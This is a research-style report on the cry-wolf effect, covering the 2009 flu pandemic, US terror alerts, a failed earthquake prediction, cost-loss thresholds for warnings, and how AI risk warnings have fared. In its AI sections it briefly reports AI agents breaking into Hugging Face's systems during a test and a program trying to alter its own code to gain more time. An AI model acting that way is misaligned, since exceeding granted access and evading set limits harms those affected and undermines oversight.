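Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, surveyed the same 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and spring 2010. Trust fell in seven of the eight institutions they asked about, and the WHO had one of the largest drops. The researchers suggest that allegations about the WHO's links with drug companies may have contributed. If so, people may have been reacting to suspected corruption more than to a false alarm. Trust also fell in the media and the food industry, which had no say in declaring phase 6, so part of the WHO's drop may have had nothing to do with that decision.

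For France there are records of what people did. Verger, Fressard and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*, used pharmacy records from a sample of about 805,000 insured people to track who collected the ordinary seasonal flu vaccine. Uptake rose during the pandemic and fell sharply the next season. Multiplying the two changes gives the net effect:

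| Group | Change in 2009/10 | Change in 2010/11 | Net change over both seasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 65 or over | +5% | −12% | −8% |
| Under 65 with diabetes | +6% | −19% | −14% |
| Under 65 with respiratory disease | +9% | −25% | −18% |
| Under 65 with heart failure or valve disease | +9% | −16% | −8% |

Uptake of the seasonal vaccine in these groups had been rising before the pandemic, and it had not recovered by 2015/16. This is strong evidence of a lasting change in behaviour. It is also evidence of a spillover, because people had argued about a different vaccine.

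The cause is less certain. Verger and colleagues mention several possible causes. The French government at first left family doctors out of the pandemic campaign. Many people feared that manufacturers had rushed the vaccine, and some believed that officials had exaggerated the pandemic. Scientists also later debated how well flu vaccines work. The records can't show how much each contributed.

Much of the distrust also came before any official verdict. In November 2009, only 17% of French adults had taken the pandemic vaccine or intended to, according to *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population* (Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues, 2010). *Influenza vaccination coverage against seasonal and pandemic influenza and their determinants* reports that only a third of the French thought the illness was severe. Many people had therefore made up their minds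 before Wodarg proposed his inquiry.

Germany also went through the WHO escalation and had its own public dispute about the pandemic vaccine. *Barriers to pandemic influenza vaccination and uptake of seasonal influenza vaccine* (Böhmer, Walter and colleagues, 2012) found that only 8.8% of adults got the pandemic vaccine. Seasonal vaccination among people aged 60 or over fell from 52.8% in 2008/09 to 50.6% in 2010/11, a relative fall of about 4%. The measured fall was smaller than in France, but the second survey was small enough that the true fall could have been just as large.

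Flu vaccination in Austria had been declining since 2006, according to *Influenza vaccination in Austria from 1982 to 2023*. Researchers who looked only at data from 2009 onward might have wrongly blamed the WHO for the whole decline.

The United States is a useful test of whether the 1976 programme did lasting harm. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) reports telephone surveys from December 2009 and January 2010 in which 41% of American adults said they had taken the pandemic vaccine, compared with 12% in France and 11% in Germany. The surveys covered only 500 people per country and may overstate uptake, since Böhmer and colleagues found a lower figure for Germany. The countries also differ in many other ways. Still, Americans would probably not have been so much more willing to take the vaccine if they still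 held 1976 against their health officials.

The virus returned the following winter, when European countries outside the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics) recorded 1,836 laboratory-confirmed deaths. *Predicting AH1N1 2009 influenza epidemic in Southeast Europe* gives figures that show no clear link between vaccination and deaths, so they don't show whether lost trust led to more deaths. Greece had vaccinated only 3.5% of its population and had many deaths, but so did the United Kingdom, which had vaccinated more than 70% of people at high risk.

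### The American terrorism colours

After the September 2001 attacks, the US government created a public scale of terrorism risk that ran from green (low) through blue (guarded), yellow (elevated) and orange (high) to red (severe). The level changed 17 times in eight years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* pointed out that officials never lowered it to blue or green. In November 2010, the country was still at yellow and airlines at orange, according to the DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page.

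Officials understandably found the scale hard to lower. A terrorist attack after they lowered it would have made the mistake obvious to everyone, but no single event could prove that they had left it too high. Even a long quiet period could mean either that the threat had passed or that the precautions were working.

A task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 said that "the escalators need to run both ways". It proposed dropping the level back to blue within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher, according to Security Debrief, a website on security policy. Officials would then have needed a reason to stay at a high level instead of a reason to leave it. A similar rule could have helped Ford's advisers in July 1976.

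The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports that the task force concluded the public was at best indifferent to the scale and at worst lacked confidence in it. The task force's members disagreed about whether to scrap it. The Heritage Foundation says that constant yellow and orange alerts desensitised the public, but cites no data. These are plausible opinions from people who knew the system well, not measurements. Some critics also suspected the Bush administration of using the alerts politically, and people who believed that would have distrusted even an accurate scale.

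Compliance would have been hard to measure in any case, because the colour-coded threat alerts, unlike Japan's stepped tsunami alerts, gave ordinary people no clear action to take. The colours did prompt agencies to plan protective measures. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, contrasts the colours with DEFCON, the military's alert scale, in which each level requires units to follow set procedures.

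In December 2010, officials recommended replacing the colours with more specific warnings, according to Security Magazine's *Homeland Security May End Color Coded Alert System* (2010). The government did so in 2011. Each new alert described a particular threat and expired on a set date unless officials renewed it.

### The New Madrid earthquake prediction

Iben Browning, a climatologist who had never formally studied earthquakes, put the odds of a major one on the New Madrid fault, in and around southern Missouri, at 50% for the five days from 1 December 1990. He believed tidal forces would set it off, according to the Southeast Missourian's *The Iben Browning prediction*.

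Experts dismissed the forecast and no earthquake came, but local authorities had prepared for one and many schools had closed. A Memphis newspaper ran a daily "Quake Watch" series with a disclaimer that experts had discounted the prediction. Journalists filled every motel in the town of New Madrid and interviewed each other, according to the Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*.

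One quiet week doesn't refute a 50% forecast, because even a perfect forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. The better reason to reject Browning's forecast was that seismologists had no evidence for his method. But a resident who had taped up the windows and kept the children home could easily have seen the forecast as simply a false alarm.

Major and Atwood's *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* found that, after the prediction failed, some people rated news about it as more believable and others rated it as less believable. A simple cry-wolf effect would have lowered the ratings. The Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) reported a study by the sociologist John Farley, which found that residents were no longer very worried about a major earthquake. The failed prediction may have reassured them, but eight years without one could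 have done the same.

This case is also the least like a government escalation. One man issued the warning and the press spread it. Officials had only prepared for what he predicted, so residents who felt misled had less reason to blame them.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing this. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

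This is the *prevention paradox*, in which a danger that people avert later looks as if it never existed. (Epidemiologists also use the term when a measure greatly helps a population but does little for most individuals in it.) Sceptics about the computer problem noted that some countries had spent much less and still had few failures. Engineers replied that they had found and fixed real faults, and that less prepared countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had repaired. The repairs prevented real failures, but some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

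In most of these cases, the government's response didn't prevent a disaster, though officials accused of overreacting have an obvious motive to claim that it did. The 1976 vaccine can't have prevented a pandemic, because the virus had gone months without spreading before anyone was vaccinated. In 2009, vaccination can't explain why the illness was mild in most people, because much of the vaccine came too late and too few Europeans took it. Preparing for an earthquake can reduce the damage but can't prevent the earthquake.

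Terrorism is different because extra guards during an orange alert might have led an attacker to give up without the public ever knowing. Officials might have had intelligence that this had happened, but they could not always publish it.

Neustadt and Fineberg recommended that officials publish their assumptions before acting and say what evidence would change their minds. They meant this mainly to help governments reconsider a programme while it was running. It would also help people judge the programme afterwards, because they could compare what happened with what officials had said they expected.

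## How many false alarms are worth accepting?

If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the precaution against it, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting for each real event. This assumes that false alarms don't make people less willing to heed later warnings. If they do, the limit falls to between 7 and 79 in the examples below, depending mostly on how many real events are likely to happen before people regain their trust.

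### The cost-loss threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the event happens, *C* the cost of taking precautions, and *L* the loss that the precautions would avoid. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and acting costs *C*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Only avoidable losses count towards *L*. If an evacuation saves people but not their houses, the houses don't belong in the calculation.

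With *L* = 100 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 1%. Out of 100 warnings that each have a 1% chance of being right, about 99 will be false alarms. Responding to all of them costs 100 and prevents one loss of 100, so it breaks even. Reuel Stallones's table for the 1976 swine flu decision in effect set *C* to zero, so any chance of a pandemic would justify acting.

A threshold of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of warnings will be false, because many will be issued at much higher probabilities. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work through a case in which forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. By their formula, if a forecaster warned whenever the probability exceeded 1%, just under 50% of the warnings would be false.

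They also apply the threshold to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, responding to an alarm costs $60, while a wolf might eat three sheep worth $600 in total. The threshold is then 10%, so the villagers, who gave up after two or three false alarms, should have tolerated nine for every wolf.

### Katja Grace's argument for warning early

The AI researcher Katja Grace uses this reasoning to defend people who raise alarms that come to nothing. Warnings usually concern very bad events, so they are worth giving even when the probability is low. Most of them should turn out to be false, even if the person giving them is right about the odds. Grace thinks people now treat a single unfulfilled warning as an embarrassment, and that this probably makes people who see real risks from AI less likely to speak up. She agrees that the boy in the fable was wrong to lie, but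 people now use "crying wolf" to describe honest warnings too.

She recognises that this could excuse any alarmist, since someone who gave only a 1% chance can say afterwards that they expected nothing to happen. She suggests keeping records of people's predictions and scoring them. That works well for weather forecasts but badly for warnings of rare events. Even if someone's 1% warnings are right 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 will all be false. It would take about 300 false alarms in a row to show with reasonable confidence that the warnings were right less than 1% of the time.

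Listeners may also take a probability as a claim that the event will happen. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong. Real people seem to do better. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students chose 100 times between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some a recommendation, and some both. False alarms undermined recommendations more than probabilities. But recommendations were better at keeping students to their usual choice when that choice was right, and giving both captured most of the benefits of each.

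However, the precaution in this game cost 25 or 75 tokens, so it was worth taking only when the chance of a loss was above 25% or 75%, respectively. The results are little evidence of how people would treat a long series of 1% warnings.

A more serious objection is that the listeners may have less to lose than the person warning them. Suppose the shepherd would lose 100 times as much from a wolf as from a wasted trip, but his neighbours would lose only 10 times as much. He should call whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, while they should come only when it is above 10%. If all his calls sound the same, they have good reason to stop coming once fewer than one in ten is true, and they will then stay home even when he is almost certain there is a wolf.

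This shows that the shepherd shouldn't use the same call for a 5% chance of a wolf as for a 50% chance, not that he should keep quiet about the 5% chance. If he states the probability and his neighbours believe him, they can respond only to the calls worth answering.

### Adding the cost of lost credibility

The simple threshold also assumes that everyone complies and that false alarms don't affect later warnings. The following formula drops both assumptions. It is an illustration, not a published result. It needs three more quantities:

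- *c* is compliance, as a share of the people warned.
- *d* is the compliance lost after one false alarm. If compliance falls from 80% to 75%, *d* is 0.05.
- *q* is the number of real events expected while the loss of trust lasts.

If the event happens, the warning saves *cL*, because only those who comply avoid the loss. Those people also pay *C* whether or not it happens, which comes to *cC*. If the event doesn't happen, the warning becomes a false alarm, and each of the next *q* events finds a share *d* of people unprotected who would otherwise have complied. That costs *dqL*. A warning is therefore worth giving when

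*pcL* > *cC* + (1 − *p*)*dqL*

Solving for *p* gives the new threshold:

*p* > (*cC* + *dqL*) / (*cL* + *dqL*)

With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and *c* = 0.8, the results are:

| Compliance lost per false alarm (*d*) | Real events while trust is low (*q*) | Threshold | False alarms worth accepting per real event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.25% | 79 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.2% | 44 |
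| 0.05 | 2 | 12% | 7 |

A *q* of 0.2 could describe an event that happens once every 50 years and a public that takes ten years to forget a false alarm. If the event happened every five years, *q* would be 2. Nearly all of the threshold would then come from credibility, and the threshold would still be 11% if precautions were free.

Estimates of *d* range from nothing measurable in some tornado surveys to about 15 percentage points between Hokkaido's two tsunami warnings. With *q* at 0.2, even 15 points would raise the threshold only to 4.6%. For rare events, protecting credibility is a reason to be somewhat more careful about issuing warnings, but it can't justify waiting until the event is likely.

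The choice of numbers can reverse the decision for a particular warning. If a warning has a 5% chance of being right, giving it saves 3 units on average with the values in the second row of the table, three times the cost of the precaution, but loses about 6 with the values in the last row. An official who cites credibility as a reason to hold back is making a claim about *d* and *q*, and should be able to give rough values for both.

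The formula leaves out any trust that a correct warning might gain or a miss might lose. Counting misses would lower the threshold only slightly, because they are uncommon when the probability of an event is low. If staying silent before a real event reduced trust as much as a false alarm does, the threshold would fall from 12% to 10.8%.

### What three published models assume

Researchers have published more elaborate models of the same trade-off, and they disagree about why people stop responding.

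| Model | Do people remember past alarms? | Why compliance falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roulston and Smith | No, compliance is fixed for each warning threshold | Forecasters warn at lower probabilities |
| Sawada and colleagues | Yes, through a running level of trust | Recent false alarms and misses |
| Rigos and colleagues | No, each order stands alone | People suspect that the authority orders evacuations too readily |

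Roulston and Smith assume that compliance equals the warning threshold raised to the power λ, where λ measures people's intolerance of false alarms. Everyone complies when λ is 0, while a forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance when λ is 1. With λ at 1, evenly spread forecasts and very cheap precautions, the best threshold is about 58%. Britain's Met Office was using a similar threshold, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone complied. With λ at 0.2 and precautions costing 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of a 1% threshold cuts the expected cost by more than half.

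These high thresholds depend on a strong assumption that compliance falls steeply as the threshold is lowered. In the second example, lowering the threshold from 30% to 1% raises the FAR only from 35% to about 50%, yet compliance falls from 79% to 40%. The largest estimate from the tornado surveys, Trainor and colleagues' figure for sheltering, would imply a fall to only about 64%. In the model, compliance drops to zero as the threshold approaches zero, although half of the warnings would still come true. People would probably not ignore a warning that was right half the time, especially if precautions were easy to take. Roulston and Smith say that the relationship between compliance and the threshold is poorly understood, and they would rather forecasters gave probabilities and left the decision to others.

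*Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) simulates 1,000 years of floods and warnings. In the basic version, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss. How well people prepare depends equally on trust and on their memory of past floods, which fades by half every 25 years. The model's equations imply that one false alarm adds about 8% to the damage from the next flood that forecasters warn of.

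According to the published version, *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, false alarms carry an "implicit cost" even when precautions are free. The best warning threshold is higher if false alarms damage trust more than misses do, and lower if misses do more damage. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data don't fully support their rule for trust.

They find that trust matters most where levees make floods rare, but in the formula above, credibility matters less when events are rare. The difference comes largely from the assumptions about forgetting. In the flood model, trust doesn't recover in quiet years, so the damage from a false alarm usually lasts until the next flood, even if that is decades away, and *q* is rarely much below 1. If people forget within a few years, *q* can be far smaller. There is little evidence on how quickly people forget. Flu vaccination in France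 fell after 2009 and stayed lower, but false alarms were only one possible cause.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) uses game theory to model an evacuation order. An authority gets a reading from an imperfect detector and decides whether to order an evacuation. A worker who can't see the reading then decides whether to obey. If evacuating is a greater burden on the worker than on the authority, the authority may order it even when the detector shows no threat, and the worker, knowing this, sometimes stays.

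The worker's situation is closer to that of the shepherd's neighbours than to the cry-wolf effect researchers usually measure, because the worker has never experienced a false alarm. Rigos and colleagues recommend a more accurate detector, since an authority that trusts a reading of "no threat" has no reason to order an evacuation. In their model, making orders more expensive for the authority also restores compliance, but it wastes money.

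The paper's worked example doesn't support its conclusion. The paper reports a cry-wolf effect when the detector is right 80% of the time, the chance of a threat is 0.05%, staying during a real threat costs $1.5 million, and leaving costs the worker $200. But even if the order carried no information, leaving would save the worker about $740 on average, so the worker should always obey. By the paper's formulas, the effect does appear if leaving costs $1,000, and the worker then obeys only about 23% of orders.

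### Warnings that officials held back

An official who worries too much about false alarms may warn too late or not at all. In November 1985, the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted and sent mudflows into the town of Armero. About 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero, which scientists had marked as in danger on a map the month before. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic or political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm. They seem to have feared the cost of a needless evacuation at least as much as the loss of trust.

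The American tornado forecasters who became more reluctant to warn after 2011 are a better documented case of officials holding back to protect their credibility. Nobody knows whether anyone died as a result.

Kerr County, Texas, was slow to send its own alert during the floods of 4 July 2025, which killed 117 people there, including 37 children. The evidence suggests the delay happened because officials were asleep or out of reach, not because they feared a false alarm, so this is probably not a third case.

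According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), federal forecasters sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m., 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt. The local forecast office had chosen to risk sending too many alerts instead of too few. The lowest grade of flash flood warning doesn't go to phones, so the office had decided to give every flash flood warning a higher grade. Forecasters began phoning the county at about 3:38 a.m., but they didn't reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the emergency coordinator until 6:19.

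The Texas Tribune (2025) reported what the county's leaders told state legislators. County Judge Rob Kelly, who was in charge of emergency management, was asleep at a house near Austin. The coordinator, William Thomas, was at home ill, and the sheriff was asleep until a deputy contacted him at 4:20 a.m. At 4:22, a fire chief asked for an alert to be sent to residents' phones. A sergeant approved it within a minute, but it did not go out until 40 minutes later.

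Two news reports hint at reluctance among officials. CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization* cites a former county official, although the Tribune reported that most of the delay came after the approval. Good Morning America reported that in 2021 some county officials had doubts about adopting a system that could text every phone in the area. Neither the CBS nor the Good Morning America report shows that anybody held back an alert that night for fear of crying wolf.

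Past false alarms may instead have affected the officials who received the warnings. Thomas told the legislators that the forecasts "were not materially different from past events that did not result in flooding". The 1:14 warning was the ninth of its kind for that stretch of river since 2020, according to the Kerr County Lead, a local news site, and none of the previous eight had been followed by mass casualties. Some of those eight may still have been correct, since a flash flood can happen without killing anyone. The Texas Tribune suggested within days of the disaster that alert fatigue could be part of the problem.

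In neighbouring Kendall County, a state official had told the emergency coordinator to be alert for heavy rain overnight. The coordinator had an "uneasy feeling", was up at midnight watching the storm, and opened the emergency operations centre at 4 a.m. In Kerr County, the most senior officials slept through the first warning, so we can't tell from their slow response whether they would have believed it.

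## Have AI warnings already lost credibility?

Sceptics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf, and a favourite example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, so this was a false alarm, though the warning was mild and heavily qualified. Few other AI warnings have clearly failed. Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI, but nobody seems to have measured whether failed warnings have made people trust later ones less.

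### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses such as fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. Because of these risks, OpenAI published only a much smaller version of the model. It called the limited release an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

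Much of that caution disappeared in the headlines. EFF, an American digital rights group, cited one that read "Brace for the robot apocalypse." According to The Next Web, OpenAI meant that it couldn't be sure the model was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, published by The Decoder seven years later, still reports that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement.

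EFF complained that OpenAI had given journalists access to the full model but not the public, and had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a proper assessment, so independent researchers couldn't check the warning. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. But some developers shared OpenAI's concern. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the researchers who built a similar text generator also decided against releasing large models.

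OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but apparently few people had tried. The delay probably didn't prevent much harm, because other developers had released larger models before November.

This is only weak evidence that OpenAI judged the odds badly. It had warned that harm was possible, and as Katja Grace argues, most honest warnings about unlikely harms will not come true. The warning was also about spam and fake news, so it has little bearing on later warnings about weapons or extinction.

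### How critics used GPT-2 in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This time there was much more evidence. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

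Anthropic later released a model of this kind to the public with added safeguards. Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took this as a sign that the company had "played the media like a fiddle" and reminded readers of GPT-2. But Anthropic had planned from the start to release such models once it had better safeguards, so the release doesn't show that the warning was false.

Marcus's article shows that GPT-2 is still used as an argument, but not that it changed anybody's mind. A critic who already distrusts AI companies will naturally pick the best-known example. The same problem arose with Japanese flood warnings, where people who disliked evacuating may have remembered more warnings as false.

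Some engineers who had reason to be sceptical believed the new warning. The developer Simon Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but expected Anthropic's caution was justified in this case. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had been receiving AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong, until "the world switched" and the reports became good. The Decoder chose these examples to show that opinion had shifted, so they may not be typical. Still, the two engineers resemble the Berlin students who could inspect the container and kept checking alarms even when most were false. Most officials can't test a model themselves, so they have to rely more on the reputation of whoever gives the warning.

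### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic took a different kind of early step when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding filters to block help with biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Its rules required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use biological and similar weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic also wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them, and to start finding their faults. It said it might remove them if they proved unnecessary.

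In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Some groups could use Claude without its safeguards, while others had only the internet. But a person who can write a good plan may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical lab work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models, including Opus 4, without safety filters, while the rest had only the internet.

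| | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for all three tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result makes the safeguards look unnecessary, but it is very imprecise because only nine people finished all three tasks. The data are consistent with AI access cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. That range includes the predicted multiple of 2.25, although the predicted completion rates were far too high. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though they couldn't rule out no benefit.

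The trial was also easier than making a weapon in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory. If few novices could finish even there, a mid-2025 model probably wouldn't have enabled many to make a weapon on their own. But even a few who succeeded could cause a catastrophe, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's assessments of later models were more worrying. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. On 1 September, it went further and judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. Later that month, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the same threshold.

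These assessments suggest that the May 2025 step was early, but they don't prove it. Treating a model as dangerous is itself a precaution, so it doesn't confirm that an earlier precaution was needed. The judgement about Mythos 5.1 is stronger evidence, but it comes from the same company and concerns a model released more than a year after Opus 4. Nobody has established whether Opus 4 itself crossed the threshold, so it remains unclear whether the step was right for that model or a false alarm.

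Anthropic's step also had only small drawbacks. The company expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, which a small chance of preventing a biological attack would justify. It gained practice with safeguards it kept using. Anthropic had said publicly that it was unsure, so a finding that Opus 4 was harmless wouldn't have contradicted its statement.

### Which predictions have failed?

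In late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But critics who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf rarely cite a prediction of disaster whose date has passed. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't predict a disaster by any particular date. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, predicted that year that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so that prediction can't be proved wrong until 2043.

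The critics have a better case against some proposals for regulation. In 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended outside audits and strict security for a class of models that began at 10²³ computing operations in training. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. People who have used such a model without incident may reasonably conclude that the threshold was too low, even though a proposal to guard against a possible disaster isn't a prediction of one.

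A warning without a date can't be proved false, but it can still lose credibility. Listeners may count every uneventful AI model release as a false alarm, which would raise the FAR they perceive even though no forecast had failed.

### Warnings that also advertise

AI companies also have a financial reason to make their products sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both "alarmist and advertising". If AI could wipe out civilisation, customers and investors may assume that it can also do routine office work. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares this suspicion to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, except that the boy "is also trying to sell shares".

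Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. Several researchers have also given up valuable shares to speak out, which would make little sense if they were trying to promote a company.

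This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't rebut Serazio's claim that they help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Credibility also depends on what listeners suspect. Swiss trust in the WHO fell after the 2009 pandemic, perhaps partly because of allegations about its links with drug companies. AI companies could lose trust in the same way even if every warning they gave was accurate.

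### The Lemoine effect

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a "Lemoine effect" in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the concern then becomes hard to raise again, even when better technology makes it reasonable.

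Their examples include a Microsoft chatbot that wrote about engineering deadly viruses, and a research program that tried to change its own code to give itself more time. They say the world did nothing in response. We would expect this if earlier alarms had dulled people's concern, but also if people had correctly judged these incidents to be minor. To support the Lemoine effect, a later, more serious incident would have to get less attention than it would have without the earlier ones.

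A more serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Newport recounts that the Associated Press called it a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about AI. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) wrote that his warning might be the first about AI to truly reach the mainstream. If earlier alarms had made it very hard to raise the subject again, neither event should have attracted so much attention.

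A weaker version of the effect could still be true. Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that "panicked warnings" after the July incident had already done damage. He blamed the panic on people's willingness to believe the AI industry's account of how powerful its agents are, and said that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents involved. Platformer argued that OpenAI could be responsible for its agents without fully controlling them. People also dismissed the incident for reasons unrelated to past alarms, such as thinking the agents were only imitating stories about hackers.

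*Should we cry "wolf"?*, a short online discussion, imagines a shepherd who sees a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If he shouts "wolf", the villagers may stop believing him, but if he says nothing, they may get used to ignoring slightly larger wolves. One commenter suggests calling on the villagers to prepare for a real wolf, which would be truthful without exaggerating the small one.

### What the polls leave out

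Past false alarms haven't persuaded most Americans that AI is safe. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

But the earlier false alarms may still have made the people who give the warnings less credible. Many Americans may be worried because of job losses or incidents they have read about, and concern might have been higher without the false alarms. Both polls also came soon after the Hugging Face incident, when Coxon's resignation had just put the subject in the news, so they may have measured concern at a peak.

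People can also fear AI without believing those who warn about it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. A poll might well count him as concerned, though he rejects the most serious warnings. Similarly, few South Carolinians in 1996 named the governor's office as their most reliable source, yet many left when the governor told them to.

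A national poll also includes few, if any, of the officials and engineers who would have to act on a warning. Members of Congress have proposed laws on frontier AI, so some officials still take the danger seriously. None of the major proposals has passed, but legislators have many reasons to oppose a bill besides doubting the warnings. Grace's survey suggests that most AI researchers hadn't dismissed the danger five years after GPT-2, though it measured what they believed about AI, not whether they trusted other people's warnings.

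No published survey or experiment seems to have measured trust in AI warnings before and after one failed. Researchers could run a simple experiment cheaply by telling a random half of the participants about the GPT-2 warning, giving everyone the same new warning, and asking whether they would support a particular response. Recruiting congressional staff and engineers would also cover people the polls leave out.

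## What would an unneeded early step against AI acceleration cost?

Nobody has measured the harm from an unneeded early step, because no government seems to have restricted AI research because AI was speeding it up. Research on hazard warnings suggests that one such step would do little lasting damage if it imposed little burden and officials could explain it. But most of that research is about people deciding for themselves whether to heed a warning, while a step against AI acceleration would apply to a handful of companies that might have no choice. If the US government escalated too early, it would probably face opposition in Congress and challenges in court, and companies would probably share less information with it.

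### What the rungs could be

Several real measures could serve as rungs, though no government has adopted them as one ladder. They are listed here in rough order of severity:

| Rung | Closest real measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies report serious incidents | California's SB 53 (within 15 days) and New York's RAISE Act (within 72 hours) | California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
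| Companies hire outside auditors | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| Government evaluators work inside companies | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress |
| Government approves each advanced model before release | MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress |
| Government limits how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress |
| Temporary moratorium on self-improving AI | California bill | Introduced on 7 December |

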